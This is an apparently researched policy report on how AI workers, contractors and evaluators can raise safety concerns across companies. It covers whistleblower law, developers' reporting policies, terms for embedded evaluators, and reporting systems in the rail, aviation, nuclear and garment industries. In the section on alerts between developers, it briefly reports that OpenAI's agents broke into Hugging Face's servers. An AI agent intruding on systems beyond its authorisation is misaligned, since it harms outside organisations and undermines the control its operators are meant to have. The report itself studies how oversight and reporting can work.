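In the United States, Rule 21F-17 prevents a confidentiality agreement from blocking a report to the SEC. California's SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not help contractors outside that definition. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is broader, giving individuals immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to another company, or disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

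Under the EU directive, a protected report does not violate a confidentiality agreement if the person who made it reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Workers cannot sign away this right.

These rules protect people, not companies, so the contractor may be free to give an authority a document that the cloud company could not lawfully send to an outside evaluator. Telling the developer about its own missing review should rarely violate the developer's confidentiality, but the evidence might include the cloud company's customer records. Partners can avoid this problem by agreeing in their contract what safety information each may send the other and who may receive it.

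### Antitrust limits on warnings between rivals

US and EU competition laws prohibit companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Sharing information can break these laws if it helps rivals coordinate their prices, output or product plans. A developer that tells a competitor about a jailbreak affecting both their models is probably acting legally, because the message helps each company repair its own product. If the two also agree to delay their next releases until they have fixed the jailbreak, the agreement restricts what customers can buy, and regulators would want to know whether safety required the delay.

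The closest official guidance concerns cybersecurity. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that the information is usually technical and very different from data on prices or business plans. Information about most jailbreaks and stolen credentials fits this description. Evidence that an unreleased model has a dangerous new capability fits it less well, because a rival can also learn from it how far the developer has got.

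Partners can also be competitors, so antitrust law can limit what they discuss. Microsoft and OpenAI compete for some of the same customers, so a joint board that discusses release dates needs more care than a hotline that forwards a bug report. The partners could show the board only the hazard, the evidence and the proposed fix, and keep sales staff out of its meetings. Antitrust law gives them much less reason to ignore the contractor's report, because receiving a warning from one worker is not an agreement between competitors.

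### Should the law protect reports of lawful dangers?

Many serious AI hazards may break no law. The Institute for Law & AI argues that protecting reports about them is essential for early intervention. A rule limited to illegal conduct also makes a worker's protection depend on facts they may not know. Under SB 53, a developer that earns more than $500 million a year commits a breach if it skips a review it promised in its published framework. At a smaller developer, the same omission might be lawful. A contractor would see the same danger in both cases and might not know what the developer earns.

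Employers have a reasonable worry about extending protection further. AI staff often disagree about risk, and if every disagreement counted as a protected report, a company might struggle to dismiss someone for unrelated poor work. Authorities might also be unable to do much with the reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* adds that the office must be able to understand and test claims that, for example, a model could help create bioweapons, and reports that the office is hiring an AI expert.

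SB 53 protects reports of lawful dangers only when the possible harm is enormous. This should keep ordinary product complaints away from the attorney general, but it requires workers to estimate the scale of the harm, which they often can't do. The contractor can show that nobody tested the model, but not whether 5 or 500 people might die as a result. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall below SB 53's threshold, whereas New York's law can cover serious harm to one person.

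It would make more sense to judge the report by the quality of its evidence than by a predicted death toll. A law could protect anyone who reasonably believes there is a specific and substantial danger and reports it in confidence to an authority or to a company able to fix it. Employers could still discipline staff for unrelated reasons, and trade secrets would stay out of public view. The developer would not have to accept the contractor's opinion or delay a release, but neither the developer nor the agency could lawfully punish the contractor for the warning.

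## What AI developers' policies and agreements provide

None of the main whistleblower laws clearly protects a contractor who takes a warning directly to the developer, but a developer can promise that protection itself. It can also agree with evaluators and rivals on what they will tell each other. These policies and agreements are good evidence of what a company has committed to, but much weaker evidence of what it does when somebody raises a concern.

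### Who can use OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers employees, interns, the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". The policy dates from 12 January 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it. A data labeller clearly qualifies. The cloud engineer might, if hosting a model counts as providing a service to its developer. Staff at a toymaker such as FoloToy probably would not, because the toymaker is OpenAI's customer.

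Where the law in the EU requires it, OpenAI extends its protection to suppliers, former employees, people who help a reporter and companies connected to the reporter. It also promises not to reveal the identity of a reporter in the EU without consent, unless the law requires it. A labeller in Ireland may therefore have clearer rights than one doing the same work in California.

The footnote that sends extended workers to their own employer first has exceptions for emergencies and for concerns about OpenAI employees, but none for concerns about the employer itself. For example, a supervisor at a labelling agency might tell the team to meet a quota by marking dangerous outputs as safe. No OpenAI employee is involved, so unless this counts as an emergency, the labeller is supposed to tell the agency, which then decides whether to tell OpenAI. Anyone the policy covers can take an AI safety concern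 to OpenAI's compliance team or its anonymous Integrity Line at any time. The labeller could therefore probably bypass the agency by reporting the dangerous outputs as a safety concern, but few labellers are likely to read the policy closely enough to notice this.

OpenAI promises to discipline anyone who retaliates, up to ending their employment or engagement. It could presumably stop using an agency that fired a labeller for speaking up, but it could not order the agency to rehire them.

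### What OpenAI does with a report

A missing safety review could count as either an AI safety concern or misconduct under OpenAI's categories. AI safety concerns include gaps in launch processes and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI manages severe risks. Misconduct includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. Someone who accuses a colleague of deliberately skipping the review can expect the investigator and deadlines that OpenAI reserves for misconduct, while someone who knows only that the record is missing may get neither. This gives people a reason to allege intent before they have evidence of it. OpenAI could remove that incentive by applying the same deadlines to both categories.

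If OpenAI's compliance team thinks an AI safety concern needs more attention, it may pass the concern to the company's senior leadership, its Safety Advisory Group or its board's Safety and Security Committee. In the policy, OpenAI asks staff to report misconduct by suppliers and partners, but it does not mention any partner's safety body or make anyone responsible for contacting one.

An employee who learned of something like the India test today would at least have a written route towards OpenAI's directors, and would not have to approach one who was leaving a meeting. But someone at OpenAI would still have to persuade Microsoft to stop.

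AIWI had assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and given the company 13 recommendations. It found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the assessment, so AIWI's influence on the changes is uncertain.

One of AIWI's three critical improvements is the new set of deadlines, and because these apply only to misconduct, the change does less for AI safety concerns than the count suggests. Besides its doubts about the compliance team's independence, AIWI had other substantial criticisms:

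- A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right to appeal or to go directly to the board's safety committee.
- OpenAI does not say whether its promises against retaliation are legally binding beyond what the law already requires.
- The policy has no measures of how well the system works, and no commitment to report on its use.

AIWI also found no written commitment to several of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates, although OpenAI may meet them in practice. The lack of an appeal is probably the most serious gap for a partner's staff. An OpenAI employee who gets an unsatisfactory answer can keep raising the matter in meetings, but an outsider may have no other way to pursue it.

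### Anthropic's channels

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Other kinds of misconduct come under policies that Anthropic had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through a NAVEX system. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), but those about the officer's own conduct go to Anthropic's president.

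This exception helps when someone accuses the officer of wrongdoing. It may not apply when a reporter thinks the officer has only misjudged whether a model meets the framework, so the officer might end up reviewing a challenge to their own decision.

It is also unclear whether outside evaluators can use the channel. Anthropic wrote the policy "specifically" for employees and board members, but AIWI thought it seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations too, and planned to ask about the exact scope. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic said it protected research collaborators and suppliers with access to its systems. Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, describes the anonymous channel as being for employees. These statements could all be true if evaluators are protected from retaliation but cannot use the anonymous channel.

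Outsiders can also reach Anthropic through a form for security vulnerabilities, programmes that pay people for finding them, and an email address where users can report jailbreaks and other safety issues. These routes suit reports of jailbreaks but not a cloud engineer's question about a missing review, because the engineer has found no flaw that a technician could reproduce.

Anthropic also requires suppliers to follow a code of conduct and apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. Its summary of the code covers legal compliance, labour rights, sourcing and privacy, but does not mention passing on AI safety warnings. Adding a duty to pass on these warnings would be a fairly easy way to reach workers several contracts away from the developer.

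### How the companies' policies compare

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on about 30 criteria. The scores predate OpenAI's revision and the publication of Anthropic's policy.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of people protected | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy easy for those people to find | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
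| Confidentiality agreements cannot block safety reports | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have almost identical overall averages, but their policies would have treated a partner's employee very differently. Anthropic and Google said they protected suppliers and research collaborators, but those people would have had trouble getting access to the policies. OpenAI published its policy but listed only current employees and contractors as protected. OpenAI's 2026 appendix for the EU covers nearly everyone on the Institute's list, so the company would probably score higher today, though the wider protection does not apply everywhere.

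None of the criteria covers whether a company passes a report to a partner that could fix the problem, or whether it tells the reporter what the partner decided. A company could therefore score 10 on every criterion even if someone like Shane Jones were still waiting for an answer.

The scores also depend on what evidence a company supplied. Google apparently told the Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives a final outcome within 90 days, and lets people who report concerns go to regulators if it misses a deadline. The Institute still gave Google zero for acknowledgement within seven days, perhaps because it had seen no document containing the promise. AIWI's *AI Companies* mentions a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. Google could rank differently in the two evaluations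 if the evaluators used different criteria or saw different documents, so neither result is enough to show how its system works.

The other companies' public documents contain less detail. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google promises in its code of conduct not to retaliate against employees or its extended workforce. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that the Institute could not find publicly, although Meta links to a reporting line. xAI has said its employees can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but that statement does not cover less urgent dangers or people who work for other employers.

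Neither the Institute's scores nor AIWI's transparency ratings cover Microsoft or Amazon. The two companies sell other companies' models, so their staff are among those most likely to notice a partner's mistake. Microsoft's safety framework gives only Microsoft employees access to its channels for raising concerns.

Even a generous policy may go unused. A large share of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed, including contractors, did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in whistleblowing training. If that is accurate, an employee could attract attention just by finding out how to report. AIWI found its interviewees itself, so the share could be quite different among all staff.

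None of the six developers AIWI rates publishes data on outcomes, which would be more informative than the wording of the policies. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics, which suggests that confidentiality does not rule out publishing such data. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and to have it reviewed internally and externally. It could start by publishing how many reports it receives from outside the company and how many lead to a change.

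### What embedded evaluators may publish

An evaluator may be able to report a hazard to the developer but not to anyone else. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post (METR, 2026), so readers knew that OpenAI could block publication, but they could not tell whether OpenAI's review had changed the findings.

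AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the developer, and no payment that depends on what they find. It also calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, access and terms. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed it in September.

The agreements that followed vary considerably in their terms, but they gave evaluators more freedom than METR had in June. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared these staff to the examiners that bank regulators place inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

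| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and some statements need its confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

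OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

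Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but people outside OpenAI should not expect Goodfire to provide the same scrutiny as an evaluator whose main product is a public report.

#### What employees tell evaluators

Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This should stop Apollo from publishing rumours or misunderstood remarks. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a check, and no other record exists, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish that. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

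Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "essential". That right discourages OpenAI from blocking awkward statements, because readers will know that it blocked something. It does not protect engineers who talk to an evaluator, and after the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, staff might reasonably want written permission before saying much.

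#### Escalating a dispute

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually specific escalation terms for disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions. Transluce first raises a disagreement with a contact at OpenAI, and then it goes to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If the disagreement remains unresolved, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted report.

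Transluce therefore has a written right to reach OpenAI's safety committee that OpenAI's policy does not give its own employees. This is a strength because a warning about an unreleased model could reach directors even though the public would never see it. The OpenAI staff who emailed executives about weak monitoring had been worried about such models. But Transluce's announcement covers disputes about the conditions of its work, and does not specify whether the committee must respond to a dangerous finding, or how quickly. It also does not provide for telling Microsoft or any other company that sells the model.

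The pilots are also short. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce is due to leave after six weeks. It and OpenAI intend to follow up with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but a model can change a good deal before then.

#### How companies have used redactions

How much a company's right to redact matters depends on what it removes. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful because it comes from an organization that had seen the redacted material.

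In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This concern may well be valid. But while METR could publish its conclusion, outsiders could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

Redactions can also hide which partner was involved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the company to remove sensitive details about organisations it works with from its published risk reports. If a report described a failure at an unnamed cloud distributor, that distributor's other clients might not realise the warning concerned them.

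#### Time to fix a problem before publication

OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is standard practice in computer security, where publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for advance warning of security vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, partly because many have no specific technical fix.

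Delay is much harder to justify when the finding is that a company skipped a safety review. Publishing that finding gives an attacker little help, while a long delay could let the company release the model before customers learn that the review was skipped. Evaluators and developers could agree on a short default delay and require a stated security reason for extending it.

### Alerts between developers

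Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings under a 2025 agreement. According to Anthropic's transparency page, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to include a broader range of outside organisations. This could matter a great deal to a company such as Hugging Face, which had not signed the agreement when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Sharing warnings with more organisations also increases the risk of leaks, so the Forum may give newcomers less detail or warn them later.

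OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been discussing safety with each other. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the talks had been under way for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Such talks could lead to faster warnings but do not oblige anyone to send them.

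Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The text sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), so a company could wait two months to send an alert and still claim to have kept its promise.

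Microsoft and OpenAI have both signed the Paris Call, which commits them to warn others about serious incidents. That commitment would probably not have applied to the cloud engineer's discovery, because a missing review is not yet a serious incident. The two companies could cover such cases by agreeing on a list of earlier warning signs, such as a release without a completed review, and naming a person at each company who must report them to the other company within a fixed number of hours.

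## Reporting systems shared by many companies

The rail, airline, nuclear and clothing industries all depend on contractors or suppliers, and each has run reporting systems that involve more than one organisation. The systems differ most in what happens after a report arrives.

| System | Who receives a report | Who has to deal with it | Pressure on a company that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
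| CIRAS (British transport) | An independent service that its members fund | The company the report is about | None from CIRAS |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | NASA | No particular company | None from NASA |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (US) | The airline, then a committee of airline, union and regulator | The airline | The regulator sits on the committee |
| Nuclear power (US) | The plant operator or the regulator | The plant operator | The regulator can fine the operator or keep the plant shut |
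| Bangladesh Accord and its successor | A safety body outside the factory | The factory | Brands can stop buying from it |

### CIRAS: taking a concern to another company

The train operator ScotRail set up CIRAS, a confidential reporting service, in 1996. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in 1999, every mainline rail company in the UK had to join a confidential reporting system, and CIRAS went national the next year, according to CIRAS's *Representatives' Handbook* (2016). The service later expanded to buses, trams and the companies that supply them, and had around 2,000 members by about 2021. CIRAS is a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the rail industry's safety body. CIRAS's members pay for the service, and unions have places on its advisory committee.

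Anyone who works for a member can use CIRAS, but the public cannot. According to CIRAS's *Speak up safely*, the concern can be about any company in the transport industry. For example, a track contractor can report a hazard at a site that another company runs. An analyst interviews the contractor, removes details that could identify them and sends a report to the company responsible for the site. That company investigates and replies to CIRAS, which passes the reply to the contractor and can take further questions back. Shane Jones had no such intermediary when he waited two weeks for an answer from OpenAI.

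CIRAS is confidential but not anonymous. It takes reporters' contact details so that it can ask them questions and send them the answer, but it doesn't give their names to the company. It mentions a location only if enough people work there to hide the reporter's identity. According to the handbook, removing details can make a concern hard to investigate, and CIRAS often declines to process a report because it can't guarantee confidentiality. An engineer who is one of three people with access to a test record might therefore get no help.

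CIRAS also has no power to investigate a company or make it change anything, and it is slow. In 2016 a report took two to three months from start to finish. CIRAS's *Report safety concerns confidentially* tells people who know of an urgent danger to go to someone who can deal with it immediately. That is sensible advice on a railway, where a signaller can stop a train, but a cloud engineer who learns of a missing review the day before a launch may not know anyone who can stop the launch.

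#### How well CIRAS works

According to CIRAS's *What are people reporting 2023/24*, 73% of that year's reports led to action and 95% of reporters said they would use the service again. These are good results, but "action" could range from repairing a platform to reminding staff of a rule, and the 95% excludes people who never trusted CIRAS enough to call. The publication also states that 69% of reporters had first tried to raise their concern internally. As with the SEC's award recipients, this figure covers only people who reached the outside channel, not everyone who had a concern.

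The main reason people gave for using CIRAS was dissatisfaction with their companies' internal responses, according to CIRAS's *Periodic insights 23/24*. Yet in CIRAS's *Our members' survey*, which 318 company representatives answered in late 2025, 99% felt that their companies dealt well with concerns, though 62% of them recognised that staff might see it differently. The representatives also listed problems with senior managers among the concerns staff find hardest to raise.

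The CIRAS finding most relevant to partner companies, given only in outline, is that reports to companies other than the reporter's employer fell in 2023/24. Contractors may have had fewer concerns about other companies' sites, or may not have known that they could report them. People won't necessarily use a reporting channel between companies just because it exists.

Critics have questioned both the need for CIRAS and the quality of the answers it obtains. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, supported it but hoped that the industry's culture would eventually make it unnecessary. RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture* (2012) reports that Gareth Llewellyn, then responsible for safety at Network Rail, the owner of Britain's main railway tracks, called it a "sticking plaster" for companies with a bad safety culture. The article also quotes Network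 Rail's answer to a concern about one of its contractors, which said there was "sufficient merit in the concerns to review the contractor". Someone who had reported the concern could not tell from this answer whether anyone had fixed the problem.

Seven people died in November 2016 when a tram overturned in Croydon, south London, probably after its driver briefly fell asleep. In *Croydon tram incident Prevention of Future Deaths Reports* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2021), the coroner noted that the lack of a "just culture" had discouraged drivers from reporting safety concerns, and asked all tram operators to consider joining CIRAS or something similar. The industry's standards body, LRSSB (2021), replied that it believed all seven British tramways were already members. It promised guidance and publicity for frontline staff, but did not say how many of them used the service.

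Someone had made a confidential report about tiring shift patterns two years before the crash, according to an opinion article in City A.M., *Whitewash Croydon tram inquest verdict raises more questions than answers*. Transport for London did not give that report to the crash investigators, and it came to light only years later. Nobody can say whether better follow-up would have prevented the crash, but if the article is right, workers had warned about the same kind of danger that probably caused it.

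#### Injuries that railway workers did not report

Fear of reporting remained common on the railway even though mainline companies had to belong to a confidential reporting system. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) looked at injuries that kept someone from their normal duties for more than three days, which companies had to report by law. It estimated that 500 to 600 of these, roughly 40% of the total, had gone unreported in two divisions of Network Rail over five years.

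RSSB estimated how many injuries had gone unrecorded from the number of major injuries, such as broken bones, which are harder to hide. Figures from similar industries and from Network Rail in other years suggested that there should be 2.7 to 3 lesser injuries for every major one. In 2009/10 Network Rail and its contractors reported about one lesser injury for every major one. A contractor that reported ten of each had therefore probably left out 17 to 20 lesser injuries. The estimate depends on the ratio being accurate, and nobody has established such a ratio for AI. Still, it would be reasonable to ask why a partner reports serious incidents but hardly any minor ones.

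Most of the under-reporting was deliberate, and RSSB traced it to Network Rail's own efforts to improve safety. Network Rail used accident rates to judge its contractors, who told RSSB that a high rate made it harder to win work. Some had unwritten policies against reporting. Many believed that Network Rail had suspended the contractor Carillion because of its accident rate, and some thought this in effect punished Carillion for reporting honestly. Workers on zero-hours contracts, who may have done as much as 80% of the contractors' work, feared getting no more shifts if they reported an injury.

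If an AI developer ranks its labelling agencies by how few incidents they report, or drops an evaluator that reports many, its partners will learn to report less.

RSSB's own confidential line for the review, separate from CIRAS, received only 40 contacts, partly because some line managers deliberately kept the notice about it from their staff. A reporting channel for AI contractors should therefore contact them directly, because an agency with something to hide can't be relied on to advertise the channel. The review does not show that CIRAS failed, since CIRAS handles concerns and does not collect injury statistics, but a confidential service could not remove the fear of losing work.

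### Two aviation programmes

#### NASA as the recipient

After an airline crash in 1974, investigators found that different parts of US aviation were not sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, asked NASA to run a reporting system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 and has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod. The FAA pays for it, but pilots can more easily admit mistakes to NASA because NASA has no power to punish them.

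FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that anyone can send safety reports to NASA, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes identifying details, analyses the reports and publishes what it learns. Because it receives reports from people at every airline, it can notice when crews from several airlines have made the same mistake at the same airport, even if each airline has seen only one case.

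Many reports are about the reporter's own mistakes, so the FAA offers limited immunity. It may not use a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case. If it learns of the violation in some other way, such as from a controller, it can still bring a case, but it will waive the penalty when the pilot meets four conditions, which CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* lists:

- the violation was inadvertent;
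- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake on 1 June, reports it on 5 June and has a clean record. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The law firm Shackelford stresses this difference in *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. A pilot who entered the airspace on purpose gets no waiver. Confidentiality is also limited, because NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

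The waiver gives people a strong reason to report, but it also makes the number of reports harder to interpret. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so some reports may describe slips that taught nobody anything new. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the system's database. The rest are not necessarily ignored, but someone who reports a rare hazard can't assume that other airlines will read about it. Unlike CIRAS, NASA does not obtain a response from the company involved. A cloud engineer who reported a skipped review through a system like this would help reveal a pattern of skipped reviews, but would probably not learn what was done about that one.

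#### A committee of company, union and regulator

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees of airlines and repair stations report to their own company. The FAA first published guidance on it in January 1997, and early tests covered only pilots at one airline, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. A manager at the airline forwards each report to a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. The three are supposed to decide unanimously whether to accept the report and what the airline should correct.

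The employer receives the report, so the programme relies less on secrecy than NASA's does. It protects people mainly through an agreement to respond with correction rather than punishment, a principle stated in FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2002). The committee will not accept reports that involve crime, substance abuse, controlled drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. The pilots' union ALPA (2025) calls these the "Big 5" exclusions and was still briefing its members on the alcohol exclusion last year. The programme is more flexible about late reports than NASA's, because FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) lets the committee decide how much a delay should count.

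The committee gives a worker a representative with a say in the outcome, which none of the AI companies' policies provides. But each committee deals with only one company's employees. If the hazard lies with another airline or a supplier, someone still has to raise it with that company.

US railways combine parts of both programmes. NASA receives reports of close calls, and the regulator, the railway and the unions sign an agreement for each site. The agreement sets out when a worker who reports is protected from both the regulator's penalties and the railway's discipline.

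That second promise would be more useful in AI, where engineers are much more likely to fear their employer than a regulator. Partners could agree not to discipline anyone who accidentally breaks an information rule and promptly reports it. Deliberate leaks would be excluded. If Jasmine Wang's account of opening an executive's email is accurate, this rule would have protected Wang from dismissal by OpenAI. It would not settle Korbak's or Balesni's case, because they shared information intentionally and the dispute is over whether their jobs allowed it.

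### Nuclear contractors and the Millstone plant

Contractors do much of the work at US nuclear plants, but only the operator holds the licence. Federal rules forbid the operator, its contractors and their subcontractors from punishing an employee for raising a safety concern. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also expects the operator to ensure that its contractors' staff can speak freely. These workers can use the plant's employee concerns programme or go straight to the NRC. If their employer fires them for doing so, they can seek reinstatement through the Labor Department.

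An operator therefore cannot treat a contractor's firing as a matter for the staffing agency alone, whereas an AI developer could if an agency fired someone for reporting a skipped review.

The NRC enforced these expectations at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In October 1996, an NRC review attributed the plant's persistent problems with employees' concerns to the working environment and management failures (NRC, 1996). The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), issued the same day, required the operator to prepare a plan for handling concerns and to have an independent body oversee it.

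Members of that body could not have had any previous direct involvement with Millstone, and the NRC had to approve their qualifications and their plan. They were to audit how the company investigated complaints of retaliation, survey its employees, and send their findings to the company and the NRC at the same time. The order set no end date, and oversight would last until the company's performance showed that it had corrected the problems.

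The company proposed a firm called Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved it. Starting in May 1997, the three held about a dozen public meetings near the plant to discuss progress.

In May 1998 the commissioners agreed that the handling of employees' concerns had improved enough to support restarting one of the reactors, Unit 3, on condition that Little Harbor continued its oversight (NRC (1999)). The company was losing money while the plant was idle, but to restart the reactor it also had to meet the NRC's other requirements, including independent checks on flaws in the plant's design and operation.

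The NRC lifted the order in early 1999. One commissioner who voted to lift it was satisfied that the company had corrected the original problems, but also mentioned recent issues that the NRC's Inspector General had raised (NRC (1999)). Little Harbor stayed on as a consultant, and the NRC kept inspecting how the plant handled concerns.

Millstone is good evidence that a regulator can make a company take employees' concerns seriously by making permission to operate depend on how the company handles them. It is weaker evidence that people at the plant came to feel safe raising concerns, because managers and employees knew that a poor assessment could delay the restart. The regulator, the NRC, had not always handled concerns well either. In 1996 a council that advised the State of Connecticut on nuclear power criticised both the company and the NRC for failing to respond to workers' concerns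 promptly and appropriately.

At Millstone, findings went to the company and the regulator at the same time, so the company could not edit a finding before the regulator saw it. This rule would be easy to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic can ask their embedded evaluators to redact some material before publication, which may be reasonable when the reader is the public. But an AI evaluator could send its full findings on the same day to the developer and to the distributor that sells the model, if both had agreed in advance.

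### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands and trade unions responded by signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding agreement. The brands accepted independent inspections of their supplier factories and agreed to stop doing business with any that refused to make repairs. The unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the agreement.

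The Accord also set up a complaints system for factory workers. The RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, has run it since June 2020, according to International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025). RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) describes the council as a joint initiative of the country's garment industry, global brands and unions.

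A worker's complaint goes to this body rather than to the factory's managers, and the body has engineers who can inspect the building. This is an important advantage over CIRAS, which has to rely on the company to investigate itself. The factory also risks losing several customers at once, because many brands have made the same commitment. If only one brand had complained, the factory might have sold its clothes to someone else.

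The International Labor Rights Forum, an advocacy group, studied the system in 2019 using complaint records and interviews with workers. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report finds Accord's independent complaint mechanism protects workers* summarises the findings. The Forum found that workers regularly used the system to report safety violations, and that the system usually got hazards fixed and protected workers from retaliation. The Forum was not neutral, since it had signed the original Accord as a witness, but it did see the complaints themselves. Its study predates the handover to the council, on which factory owners are represented.

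For most of its history, the system could not process many complaints because they were not about safety. In November 2025 the council began to accept complaints about matters such as wages, overtime and severance pay, starting with about 1,000 factories and more than 50 brands. The expansion was due to cover all participating factories from May 2026, according to *BGMEA concerned over Bangladesh RSC's labour rights expansion* (Singsit, 2025). BGMEA, the factory owners' association, had reservations about the expansion.

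The narrower scope probably also kept some safety information out of the system. A worker whose complaint about unpaid overtime goes unaddressed may not come back to report a blocked fire exit. The people running an AI intake would face a similar choice about scope when a data labeller complained about quotas, which can be both a labour and a safety issue.

Even a trusted complaints system will miss some problems, as the noisy survey of Bangladeshi garment workers suggests.

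### How far the comparison with AI holds

In all of these systems, someone outside the reporter's management helps handle the report. The systems also benefited from conditions that are weaker or missing in AI.

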